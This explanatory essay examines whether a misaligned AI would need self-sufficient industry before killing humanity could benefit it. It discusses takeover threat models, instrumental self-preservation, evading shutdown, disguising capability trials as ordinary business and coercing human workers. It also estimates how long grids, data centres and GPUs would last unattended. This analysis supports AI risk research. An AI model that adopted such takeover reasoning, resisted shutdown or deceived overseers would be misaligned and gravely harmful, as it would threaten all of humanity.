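# Must an AI be able to run its own industry before it could gain from killing humanity?

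## What are AI takeover, a mass-casualty strike and self-sufficiency?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes. Researchers and governments often use a wider term, loss of control. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the term for scenarios where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining safeguards. If a program copied itself onto stolen servers and evaded every attempt to delete it, that would be a loss of control but not yet a takeover, because the program would control nothing beyond those servers.

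Takeover is a question about future systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* could cite AI systems that use limited control-undermining abilities in certain scenarios. It treats this as evidence about component capabilities, which falls well short of showing that any current system could cause a full loss of control.

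### Misaligned goals and the reason to keep running

Most accounts of takeover start from a misaligned AI, meaning an AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment can arise without malice or a bug in the code, because developers train a model by adjusting it until it does well on a mathematical objective, and that objective often captures only part of what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a model that is trained to predict the next word when its developers want it to give accurate and helpful information.

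In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defended two theses that much of the later literature takes as its starting point. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine would not necessarily see a strange goal as strange and drop it. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, since some things are useful for almost any purpose.

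Staying in operation is the clearest of these intermediate goals. Suppose an AI's goal is to have as many digits of pi as possible on record a thousand years from now. If it predicts that the record will hold fewer digits if it is switched off, then a plan that keeps it running scores better than one that doesn't, even if the AI neither fears death nor values its own existence. The same reasoning applies if the goal is to make paperclips or cure patients. The AI has reason to protect the pursuit of its goal, so a copy or successor with the same goal will do as well as the original machine.

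This reasoning depends on the AI having a long-term goal. An AI that aims only to finish today's spreadsheet has little reason to care about next year's electricity supply. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, finds it far from obvious that advanced systems would have long-term goals. But it also observes that much of the supposed motive for killing everyone would disappear without such goals, because that motive rests largely on the usefulness of controlling as many resources as possible.

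### Why some writers replace conquest with a strike

The older picture of takeover resembles a war. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky considers a version where the AIs are no cleverer than people. By defeat he means that the AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain us all. He supposes that an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer arrives around 2036, and estimates that the computing power used to train it could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be over 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and equal to roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population.

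In Karnofsky's account, AIs couldn't win by numbers alone, because people who realised what was happening could attack or shut down the few places that hold most of the servers. The AIs would therefore need what he calls a headquarters, which is property where they can safely run servers and factories, and build robots and military equipment. To get one, they might recruit or threaten people, earn money, and disguise what they are doing on a company's machines. If they won without exterminating humanity, someone would have to guard, supply and administer billions of unwilling survivors.

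Every item on that list is subject to the industrial bottleneck, the limit that machines, materials, energy and physical labour place on what an AI can do. Software can copy itself quickly wherever there are computers to hold it, but tanks and substations must be built in factories, and an AI on rented servers owns no factories.

A mass-casualty strike is an attack meant to kill most or all people, used in place of conquest and occupation. It seems to offer a badly outnumbered AI a way to win without soldiers, the weapons they carry or administrators, because it kills the people who might otherwise bomb data centres or need governing. The best-known statement of the idea is in *AGI Ruin*, a list of arguments published in 2022 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. He writes that losing a conflict with a sufficiently capable AI looks at least as deadly as everybody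 on Earth falling over dead within the same second. MIRI, the research institute he co-founded, holds that if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like present methods, the expected outcome is human extinction.

In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI that kills everyone no longer needs people to keep its power on. The same passage of *AGI Ruin* has the AI reach overpowering capabilities "independent of human infrastructure", which he thinks would be easy for a capable enough system. The pessimists' leading text therefore already contains an answer to how an AI would manage without human industry, but the answer depends on technology that nobody has built.

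Sceptics also list this requirement. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, named four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and be able to carry on without human support. Vermeer included the last because the AI would have to kill the remaining people after society began to collapse. Even if a single strike killed everyone, the AI would still need to carry on without human support, because its computers need maintenance.

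That need applies to killing everyone, not to takeover itself. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep robust control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

### What a running AI depends on

A large AI model runs on thousands of accelerators, chips built for AI calculations, housed together in a data centre. They turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, which pumps, fans and chillers must constantly remove. The electricity comes over a grid from power plants, many of which burn fuel delivered by pipeline, rail or ship. Parts fail throughout this system, and somebody has to make replacements. The accelerators wear out too. AI Impacts estimates that GPUs, the most common kind, last about five to seven years.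 New ones come from fabs, the factories that make computer chips. Fabs depend on a supply chain in which each step has only a few key firms, often on different continents, and much of the know-how exists only in engineers' heads. Cotra traces this chain from the lithography machines used to etch the chips, to the silicon wafers they are etched on, to the specialised mines that yield quartz pure enough for making wafers. Ships, lorries and roads connect all these places, and they need fuel and spare parts too.

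Nobody has a good count of how many people it takes to keep today's AI systems running. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, Cotra guessed tens of millions and said she would like to see someone map the whole production chain to find out. Her guess could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. The number also depends on which industries are counted, since chipmaking and energy are hard to separate from the rest of the economy. Lee, a journalist who has written about robots and self-driving cars, emphasized how scattered the work is. People climb telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable and squeeze through crawl spaces to connect it, and if a material comes from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine.

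### Cotra's test and the four levels of self-sufficiency

Self-sufficiency is the state in which AI systems and their machines could maintain, replace and multiply themselves if every human died. The idea in this form comes from Cotra's post of 5 January 2026, published during one of the recurrent arguments over whether artificial general intelligence had already arrived. She thought that term too vague to be worth arguing over and proposed a more concrete milestone, a self-sufficient population of AIs that could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

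The test applies to the whole system of AIs, their chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that maintain that industry, so a brilliant model on a laptop would fail. "Suddenly" means there is no grace period in which people could hand over their jobs. "Indefinitely" means growth up to hard physical limits, whether those turn out to be in space or at the Earth's carrying capacity for machines. Cotra expects the AIs would design ever more intelligent successors, but she doesn't require this because she wants to keep the threshold minimal. She says today's AI systems clearly lack the capabilities to pass, and she and Lee sharply disagree about when they might.

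Her test implies four levels of work, each harder than the one before. The first is operation. To stay switched on, the machines have to run and fuel the existing power plants, grid and cooling. The second is repair. Equipment breaks down, so they also have to find a failed pump, for example, and fit a spare from the shelf. The third is replacement, which begins when the spares run out or a whole machine is beyond repair. This is much harder, because the machines must now make pumps, transformers and chips, along with the tools for making them. The fourth is growth, which requires doing all of this faster than equipment wears out.

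A little arithmetic shows where replacement ends and growth begins. Let *K* be the number of accelerators in use, *L* their average life in years and *P* the number that the AI's own factories turn out each year. If the accelerators are of evenly mixed ages, about *K*/*L* of them fail in a year, and the stock changes by

*P* − *K*/*L*.

If accelerators last five to seven years, an AI population running on a million of them has to make between about 143,000 and 200,000 new ones every year to keep that number constant. The same calculation applies to robots, transformers and everything else that wears out, each with its own lifetime *L*. Better software can ease this requirement for a while, since the AIs could distil themselves into smaller models and fit more copies on the same chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out eventually.

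Her test requires growth, and in places more than growth. The AIs must find new raw materials as old ones run short, cope with the heat and pollution of their own industry, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Bare survival for a few decades would require none of this. An AI population that could replace every worn part but never expand would fail the test, even though it would outlast the people who built it.

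An AI population that could not sustain itself on the day all humans died might still have enough robots, power and computing to build what it lacked before the old equipment failed. Its starting capacity is the smallest set of these resources that would let it do this. The size of that set matters a great deal because a full industrial economy is hard to acquire and easy to notice, while a small stock of machines might be neither.

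### Having the ability and having it in place

Suppose an AI could use robots to run every power station in a country better than the present staff, but people still did the work because nobody had bought the robots. Cotra uses a case like this to show that self-sufficiency depends on more than capability. If the staff died, the AI might struggle to build and deploy robots quickly enough to maintain the grid it ran on, though she allows that it might find some creative way out.

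Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage of her definition, because she expects deployment to follow soon after capability. Once AI can handle every part of its own production, she argues, AI companies, chipmakers and their suppliers will race to automate, and regulation, habit and physical obstacles will delay them by no more than a couple of years. Lee expects a longer gap, based on his experience of robotics. He notes in his debate with Cotra that Waymo has working self-driving technology but will still need years to build up its fleet. He allows 10 to 20 years to get from a humanoid robot prototype with all the capabilities of a person to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines. They disagree partly about what AI will be able to do, but much of their disagreement is about how long factories, financing and regulatory approval will take once the AI is ready.

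It is easy to overrate an AI's ability. AI Impacts points out that most people have hands capable of skilled work but still have to learn each skill, so an AI with perfect robotic hands would not automatically know how to run a chip plant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a similar gap in software, where tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. Deployment is easier to observe than ability, because one can visit a plant and see which jobs people still do. Even so, Cotra expects a period when robots work throughout the production chain, people still do a few tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

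## Why would killing humanity not remove the industrial bottleneck?

Killing everyone would kill the people who run an AI's power stations, repair its cooling systems and make its chips, even though it would spare the AI from having to defeat armies or govern survivors. AI Impacts writes that "Murdering all humans is suicide for the TAI." TAI stands for transformative artificial intelligence, roughly an AI powerful enough to change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Yudkowsky pictures everyone falling over dead at once. AI Impacts objects that making the other side lose is not enough to win a conflict, because both sides can lose.

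The industrial bottleneck would remain after the strike. Even if the AI no longer had to arm forces for a war, it would need factories to stay switched on, because there would be no working human economy left to buy or steal new parts from.

### The argument step by step

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. The AI has a goal that it can achieve only if it, or a successor with the same goal, keeps running long after the strike.
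2. The machines it runs on need fuel and wear out.
3. People now do the work of fuelling, repairing and replacing those machines.
4. A successful strike kills those people.
5. So the AI must have some other way of getting that work done before it strikes.

It is hard to dispute that machines need fuel and wear out. People do disagree about how fast they wear out, and that rate determines how long the AI has to find replacements. Human workers maintain the machines today, but automation could change that. A strike that killed everyone would kill all of these workers, but a strike would not do so if the AI kept some of them alive.

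An AI Impacts post, which also appeared on the online forum LessWrong as *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, bases much of its case on how hard the human work is to copy. Engineers learn chipmaking through apprenticeship and experience, and other organisations have struggled to reproduce their knowledge. One LessWrong reader doubted, "to the point of disbelief", that any such knowledge would stay lost to an AI that knew people had once had it and could see and handle things as well as they could. The two positions are close, because an AI might be able to rediscover how to run a chip plant but still need ten years to do it. The question would then be whether its existing chips would last that long.

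### Why a careful AI would test itself first

AI Impacts grants that a very capable AI could potentially work all of this out on its own. But it argues that the AI would have to be confident before the strike that it could do so, and that it could only gain that confidence by trying the work and succeeding. An AI that skipped the trials would be risking its whole future on untested skills.

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI's survival depends on twenty unfamiliar industrial processes, that it gives each one a 95% chance of working, and that the chances are independent. The chance that all twenty work is then about 36%. If trials raised its confidence in each process to 99%, the chance would be about 82%. These figures are pessimistic because they allow no second attempts. An AI that had years could find out why a process failed and try again, so the value of testing beforehand depends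 on how long the old equipment lasts.

AI Impacts agrees that an AI could run the trials before killing humanity, but thinks people would notice. Finding out whether an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining its own electric grid seems much easier than finding out whether it is lying about its goals. People might even ask an AI to prove that it could recreate itself, for example by designing von Neumann probes, which are spacecraft that build copies of themselves. AI Impacts considers this request obviously dangerous.

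This answer assumes that the trials would look suspicious, but many of them might look like ordinary business. If a chipmaker puts an AI in charge of robots on its production line, the company is paying for the test the AI needs, and the AI doesn't have to hide anything to learn whether it can do the job. It would still have to test itself on the processes that no company had handed over, and it might not be able to do that unnoticed.

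The AI might also enslave skilled people, or persuade them to help, until it has learned their skills itself. AI Impacts replies that it would need the cooperation of all the relevant people around the world, which seems significantly harder than winning over a small group of its own choosing. Cotra gives this route more weight. She thinks AIs could reach self-sufficiency partly by manipulating or coercing people into building the infrastructure for them, perhaps in secret, as the misaligned AI does in the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*. In her version, though, the AI would still build its industry before killing humanity, because it would be using people to help build it.

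One reader of the AI Impacts post complained that AI Impacts never tries to see the problem from the AI's side. The reader accepted that a power-seeking AI would need the Earth to remain hospitable to humans for at least some time, and thought it an interesting question how long. But the reader said that someone who wanted to solve the AI's problems would have noticed partial solutions that the post overlooks. The complaint is fair, because AI Impacts makes a good case that an AI depends on human work but gives little idea of how much of that work the AI would have to replace, or how soon.

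### Robots before the strike

A pessimist can arrive at the same order of events. Another LessWrong post, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, lists five properties an AI's infrastructure would need for the AI to kill everyone and rule afterwards. The infrastructure would have to stay hidden until the strike, let the AI kill everyone at once, work without people, be quick to build, and give the AI far more computing power than chips do. Nanotechnology, meaning microscopic machines that copy themselves and place individual atoms, would have all five.

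The post acknowledges that many people think both such machines and superintelligence are unlikely, so it also describes a world where neither is possible. In that world, the AI first takes power in one country through human puppets. It then builds an industry in which robots build more robots, including humanoids to operate machinery designed for people. Chip fabs are the main difficulty. The post says this stage may take around a year, but this is a guess with no supporting calculation. The AI attacks the rest of humanity only once this industry is in place.

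The post's claim covers only extinction that leaves the AI better off. An AI without robots could kill everybody and itself, or it could rule the world by enslaving people. It needs "human-independent robotic infrastructure" only if it wants to rule a world with no humans in it.

It also sets a very high bar by expecting the robot industry to grow to a size comparable to the world economy. The AI needs much of that industry because of the war in the scenario. It holds one country while the others can still bomb it, so it needs many autonomous robots and secret data centres that could survive retaliation. A strike that killed everyone at once would leave nobody to retaliate. The AI would then need only enough industry to maintain itself, and a modest population of AIs might need far less than eight billion people do.

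### Full self-sufficiency or just enough to start with

"The AI must have some other way of getting that work done before it strikes" can mean two things. The stronger reading is that the AI must already be fully self-sufficient. Cotra comes close to this when she writes that AIs would need to be self-sufficient before they killed every last person, or they would destroy themselves too. Her test for self-sufficiency is demanding because it requires growth as well as survival.

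On the weak reading, the AI needs only enough starting capacity to build the rest before the old equipment fails.

The premises support the weak reading much more easily. They show that the AI will need new chips when its present ones die, so it needs good reason to expect that it will have a working chip plant by then. They don't show that it needs the plant on the day of the strike. The same goes for transformer factories and quartz mines.

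A simple condition makes this more exact. For each kind of thing *i* that the AI depends on, let *T*ᵢ be the time for which the existing stock, spares included, would last after the strike. Let *B*ᵢ be the time the AI would need before it could supply that thing itself, starting from the machines it holds on the day. The AI survives if

*B*ᵢ ≤ *T*ᵢ for every *i*.

The strong reading requires *B*ᵢ to be zero for everything, whereas under the weak reading the inequality only has to hold. If a cooling pump will need servicing tomorrow, the AI must be able to do it by then, so *B*ᵢ for the pump must be close to zero. If an accelerator will last another five years, the AI has up to five years to find a replacement. The AI must therefore be able to operate its equipment and do urgent repairs on the day it strikes, but it could learn to manufacture many of the replacements later.

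The inequality makes the task look a little too easy because the projects depend on each other. An AI building a chip plant needs electricity the whole time. If its power fails in the third month and it can't restore it, it can't finish the plant, even if its chips would have lasted for years. Each project therefore has to survive the earliest breakdown among the things it relies on, which raises the starting capacity the AI needs. The AI can also reduce the capacity it needs, for instance by switching off most of its accelerators and keeping them as spares.

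To get from the premises to the strong reading, an optimist also has to assume that the AI could not build the missing capacity in time after the strike. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the fact that people do the upkeep today. AI Impacts' point about confidence helps the optimist somewhat, because an AI that could rebuild might not be sure of it, and a cautious one would put off the strike until it was.

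Waiting also has risks, however. *But why would the AI kill us?*, a LessWrong post, argues that humans who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a problem for the first. An AI that feared a rival might strike even if its plan for rebuilding was more uncertain than it would otherwise accept. How much risk it would take depends on what it expects to lose by waiting, which can't be determined from the premises alone.

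Even on the weak reading, an AI with no machines to do physical work for it could not keep itself running, however clever it was. The replies on LessWrong mostly do not refute this. The reader who doubted that human know-how would stay lost also suggested that an AI might have so much automated industry that it would have years to learn how to repair and expand it. That is a good reply to the claim that the AI would need to be fully self-sufficient, but it assumes that somebody built the automated industry before the strike.

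### An AI that does not need a future

The argument so far depends on the AI needing to keep running after the strike. AI Impacts admits that its argument does not apply to an AI without long-term goals, though such an AI would also have less motive to kill everyone. This point about motive applies only to AIs that would kill people to gain power.

Some long-term goals would be fully achieved once everyone was dead. If an AI wanted to keep all future greenhouse gas emissions from human activity as low as possible, killing everyone would bring those emissions to zero permanently, whether or not the AI was still running. It would not need a power station afterwards. An AI that wanted a growing record of the digits of pi would need one, because something would have to keep calculating. The first premise therefore requires a long-term goal that also needs continued work.

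An AI could also want a future and misjudge its chances of having one. In the LessWrong discussion of the AI Impacts post, a reader imagined a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 program whose creator told it to destroy humanity. The successor plays the part of an evil AI without thinking through the consequences, and seizes enough computing, communications and power to do enormous damage. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to reach the right people, but "no one is there to pick up the phone". The reader compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war, and worried that it might happen sooner than a competent takeover because it requires a less capable system.

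Another reader thought a lethal mistake of this kind unlikely, since an AI able to kill everyone in an instant would probably have foreseen such an obvious problem. But the reader was not certain, because AI systems so far have failed in very inhuman ways while being superhuman at a few narrow things. The more planning a strike takes, the less likely a system capable of it would be to forget about electricity. It is easier to imagine an AI overestimating how well its robots can supply that electricity.

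RAND's May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, is relevant to these cases because its requirement that an AI be able to operate without human support does not depend on what the AI wants afterwards. Vermeer, the lead researcher, and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could succeed, leaving aside whether it would try. In Scientific American, Vermeer points out that killing 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The report includes the requirement because of those survivors.

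The report expresses doubt that an AI could do this at present. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the report concludes that once enough people had died, "the infrastructure that AI currently depends on for functionality would almost certainly shut down". Until then, the AI would need human helpers or generally capable robots for its physical work. Even an AI that didn't care about its own survival would therefore have to keep itself running until it had killed everyone.

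An AI that needs to last only until the last people are dead must run and repair its equipment until then, but it may never need a chip plant. That is a lighter requirement than the one AI Impacts describes. If the AI's power failed halfway through, the strike would kill most of humanity but not everyone. According to the report, as quoted by The Sociable, the survivors would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe, so extinction could still follow after the AI had stopped working.

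The first premise thus limits the argument to deliberate takeover. If the argument is right, an AI that wants lasting control has a reason not to strike before it can run its own industry. An AI whose goal is complete when people are dead has no such reason, and an AI that overrates its robots will believe it can already run its own industry. The argument also doesn't show that an early strike would be physically impossible.

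Present systems offer little evidence about which kind of AI to expect. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) reported that AI would have to get much better at long-term autonomous planning and at resisting shutdown before it could bring about doomsday. It also pointed to recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously. Even a clear case of a model evading shutdown would be hard to interpret, because the model might only be trying to finish its current task. A model that gave up some success on that task to keep running for a distant goal would be better evidence for the first premise.

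### Which premise each reply denies

The first premise, that the AI needs to keep running long after the strike, is false for an AI whose goal is met once humanity is gone and for an AI with no long-term goals. An AI that misjudges its abilities fits every premise, including the first. The argument is right that this AI would not be able to keep itself running, but humanity would already be dead by the time it stopped.

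Some readers argue that an attack would not remove the human labour, because the AI would keep some people alive as workers. One of them suggested on LessWrong that the quickest path to self-sufficiency, and the one needing the fewest resources, would probably involve keeping a number of humans around, possibly for generations. In that case the AI would not have killed everyone, and it would have to feed, guard and direct the people it spared, so it would still face a smaller version of the problem of governing survivors.

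Yudkowsky and others who expect nanotechnology deny that people will still be doing the upkeep when the AI strikes, as do those who expect ordinary robots to have taken over the work by then. Both groups can accept that an AI must be able to run its own industry before it could gain from killing humanity, because they think it will have that ability by then. A reader of the AI Impacts post similarly argued that the scenario of everyone dying in an instant already assumes an AI that has secured its independence from humanity.

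People who expect stockpiles and equipment that wears out slowly to give the AI years to rebuild accept all four premises. But they reject the further claim that the AI could not build what it lacks in time, so they also reject the conclusion that it must be fully self-sufficient first.

Some critics of the RAND report also don't dispute the premises but change the order of events. They argue that conquerors seldom kill all their subjects, because they only have to break resistance. The Netherlands, with about nine million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed roughly a thousand people. An AI that had gained control this way could take as long as it liked to build its industry with human labour, then kill people if it still had a reason to. It would depend on human workers for years, as the optimists say, but those workers would no longer be free to switch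 it off.

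## How long would power and computing last with nobody to tend them?

Electricity would probably fail long before the chips did. The chips can run for years, but they are useless without power, and a power grid needs adjusting from minute to minute. No study covers a grid whose whole staff died at once. The nearest evidence comes from planning for severe pandemics, a power engineer's answer to a question about zombies, and accidents that show how quickly a fault can spread.

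### How a grid loses its balance

Grids store little electricity, so power stations must generate almost exactly as much as customers use at every moment. If demand suddenly drops, the generators speed up and the frequency of the current rises above normal (60 hertz in North America). Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the system, according to the *Incident Review* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. If frequency or voltage rises too far, equipment disconnects to prevent damage, and each disconnection upsets the balance again.

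This happened on a small scale in Virginia on 22 July 2026. A mechanical failure took one high-voltage line out of service, and nearby data centres reacted to the disturbance by switching to backup power. PJM, which runs the regional grid, found that this raised the voltage and caused a second group of data centres to disconnect. The grid lost about 3,800 megawatts of demand, nearly 4% of PJM's total. The frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, according to PJM's *Dominion July Loss of Load Event* (2026). Operators turned generators down and brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes.

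The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in under 90 seconds on 28 April 2025, and more than 50 million people lost power, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. High voltage made solar plants disconnect, and Digital Substation describes how those disconnections triggered more. Crews needed 12 hours to restore supply in Portugal and 16 in Spain, and without them the power would have stayed off. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, called the blackout the first of its kind, so it shows only that such a collapse is possible.

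If a strike killed everyone, electricity demand might fall gradually rather than within seconds. Fridges, heaters and street lights would stay on, while factories would stop one by one as their machines jammed or ran out of material. A large fall is manageable if it comes slowly. *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics* (Wormuth, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that demand during the Covid lockdowns was 25% below the previous year's level in Spain and about 18% below in Italy. Those grids kept working, but they had operators to turn the power stations down.

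### How long power stations run unattended

The most detailed estimates come from Una's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a piece for the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope. Una, who had spent many months in power station control rooms, considered what would happen if their staff disappeared within hours. The table gives Una's estimates for North America, along with the fuel each kind of plant could draw on if it were still staffed.

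| Plant | Time unattended | What stops it | Fuel if operators remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours | Unanswered alarms, empty coal bunkers | 45–60 days, or six months at reduced output |
| Gas | 1–3 days | Falling pipeline pressure, faults in the steam equipment | Little or none on site |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault that requires an operator's response | A year or more |
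| Hydro | Days or weeks | Equipment failure | Indefinite with normal rainfall |
| Wind and solar | No estimate | Loss of the surrounding grid, equipment failure | None needed |

Coal plants do worst because they need so much attention. In Una's experience, a critical alarm requires an operator about every one to three hours, and somebody has to drive the bulldozer that pushes coal onto the conveyor. Gas turbines are much more automated, and at one plant where Una worked, they ran essentially unattended for three days at a time. But they depend on pipelines, and some pipeline controls and equipment need electricity, so a blackout could cut off the gas to plants that could otherwise keep running.

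The grid would fail sooner than its best power stations. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within four to six hours, that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24 hours, and that only a few sites would still have power after a week. National Geographic likewise estimates that fossil-fuel plants would run for 24 hours or less without a continuous fuel supply. These are informed guesses, and Una's are about twenty years old, from a time when coal supplied about half of US electricity. Wormuth and colleagues note that renewable energy had overtaken coal by 2020.

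Solar and wind farms need no fuel deliveries, but they connect to the grid through electronics that can shut them off during a disturbance, as happened in Spain. Most are also designed to stop feeding a grid that has gone dead. A solar array wired directly to its own batteries and servers would avoid both problems, but it could run only as many chips as its panels could power.

*Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) describes how a severe pandemic could lead to a loss of power. Storms damage the lines, and too few crews are left to repair them. The mismatch between supply and demand grows until power stations shut down automatically, and there aren't enough workers to restart them. Communications and fuel extraction then fail, so replacement parts stop arriving. Some of these failures happen within 24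 hours, and others take days or months. The whole sequence takes weeks because workers fall ill gradually. If everyone died at once, the shutdowns could begin on the first day.

Pandemic plans also show how few people can keep a grid going for a while. In March 2020 the utility National Grid moved 200 workers to a secret site, where most lived in company vehicles, and replaced them with another 200 at the end of the month. Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues (2025), in *Developing contingency plans to protect vital sectors in extreme pandemics*, warn that without enough planning, energy companies could run out of control-room staff in a few weeks. They add that nuclear plants need refuelling every 18 to 24 months, a job for hundreds of specialists. An AI might do control-room work without a body, since it is mostly reading instruments and sending commands, but refuelling a reactor is physical work.

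### What an AI at the controls could change

An AI that had planned for the aftermath would not leave the control rooms unattended, so a better comparison is Una's gentler scenario, in which operators have time to prepare. They cut power to whole districts, disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily, and split the grid into islands so that one plant's failure doesn't shut down the others. To make 45 to 60 days' worth of coal last six months, they would have to burn it at roughly a quarter to a third of the normal rate.

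The AI could cut much more than that, because it would have no homes or hospitals to supply. If each accelerator draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 100,000 of them need 150 megawatts. PJM's customers were using almost 100,000 megawatts on the morning of the Virginia accident. One hydroelectric station of moderate size could run the whole data centre, and its reservoir would refill naturally.

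To use that station, however, the AI would need working control over both the station and the lines between the two sites. It would have to disconnect the other customers in step with the generators, or it would cause the imbalance it was trying to avoid. If the island lost power anyway, restarting it might require someone to throw a switch or inspect a damaged breaker. Hydro could plausibly last for years this way and nuclear for one refuelling cycle, but no operator has tried to run either for that long with no staff on site.

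### Batteries, generators and cooling

When a data centre loses grid power, its batteries take over instantly, but NERC explains that these only cover short disturbances or the time needed to start a backup generator. After a fault in July 2024, about 1,260 megawatts of data-centre demand stayed off the grid for hours, largely because of controls that count disturbances. Three disturbances within a minute typically cause these controls to switch the site to backup power until somebody reconnects it manually. With nobody there, such a site could run out of diesel while the grid still worked, unless the AI could operate the switch itself.

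The diesel would run out quickly. A large generator gets roughly 4 kilowatt-hours from a litre, so a 150-megawatt site would burn about 900,000 litres a day, or some 30 road tankers. Mulhall and colleagues point out that after a catastrophe, operators without priority contracts may be unable to get more fuel. After a strike there would be no deliveries at all. A data centre with its own gas turbines could run without the grid, but it would still need gas from the pipeline, which Una's experts expected to hold its pressure for only one to three days.

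If a cooling pump stops, servers normally shut down within minutes to prevent damage, so the chips survive but can't run until the pump is running again. One worn bearing might therefore idle thousands of working chips. The number of chips an AI can use is the smallest of the number that still work, the number it can power and the number it can cool.

Mulhall and colleagues cite a survey in which more than 70% of data-centre outages were related to human error. This gives some support to the idea that a data centre might run better without staff for a time. But staff also repair the equipment, and the survey doesn't show how long a site would last without them.

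### How often accelerators fail

Most published failure rates come from training, when thousands of accelerators work in lockstep and one fault can stop them all. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a 504-GPU cluster, cites an estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure about every 30 minutes, or around 17,500 a year. That is 0.175 failures a year for each GPU. *MCCL* (2026) cites a calculation that even if each network link lasted five years on average, links alone would cause the first failure in a cluster that size within half an hour.

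Other clusters have failed at very different rates. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites a 3,000-GPU cluster that averaged 56.6 hours between failures at its best, or about 0.05 failures per GPU each year. It also describes Meta's training of OPT-175B on 992 GPUs, which had to restart every 14 hours, or about 0.63 restarts per GPU each year.

These rates count interruptions, many of which end with a restart and no dead chip. Published figures for permanent damage are harder to find. *ReviveMoE* (2026) reports that IBM encountered hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. In Alibaba's network, only 0.057% of the links between servers and switches failed in a month, or about 0.7% in a year.

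A surviving AI would also be less fragile than a training run. It could stop training and just run, so a broken server would take down only the copies that used it. Much of the upkeep is diagnosis. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says the language model's developers cut their cluster's daily failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tracking down recurring errors and excluding faulty machines. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that with newly introduced accelerators, the cause of a fault is often so unclear that an expert has to work through the logs. A capable AI could read the logs itself, but it would need a robot to change a power supply.

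AI Impacts' figure of five to seven years for the life of a GPU corresponds to a constant failure rate of 14–20% a year. That falls within the range of the training figures, but those include faults that a restart would fix. Owners also often retire GPUs because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, which would not matter to an AI that couldn't get newer ones. Five to seven years is therefore a reasonable estimate of a GPU's working lifetime but a poor estimate of its physical limit, and well-kept chips could last considerably longer. Heat and dust in a neglected building would shorten their lives. Newer designs might also fail sooner, since H100 GPUs run less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter*.

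### How a stock of chips shrinks

If every working accelerator has the same chance of failing permanently in any given year, the number left after *t* years is

*N*(*t*) = *N*₀ · e^(−*ft*),

where *N*₀ is the number at the start and *f* is the yearly failure rate. Starting with 100,000 accelerators and making no new ones gives these results, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| Yearly failure rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
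|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95,100 | 77,900 | 60,700 |
| 10% | 90,500 | 60,700 | 36,800 |
| 20% | 81,900 | 36,800 | 13,500 |

Even at the worst of these rates, more than a third of the chips still work after five years. AI Impacts' figure of five years is an average life, so it gives the AI more time than it first seems to. The AI also may not need most of the chips. If 1,000 were enough to run the copies it depended on, the stock would take 23 years to fall to that number at an annual failure rate of 20%, and 92 years at 5%.

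Those periods are probably too long, because the formula assumes that old chips are no more likely to fail than young ones. Solder joints crack and other components age, so losses would probably speed up. The formula also assumes that chips fail independently, but a flood or fire could destroy the whole stock in a day, and a failed cooling system could make every chip useless at once.

### Rationing and salvage

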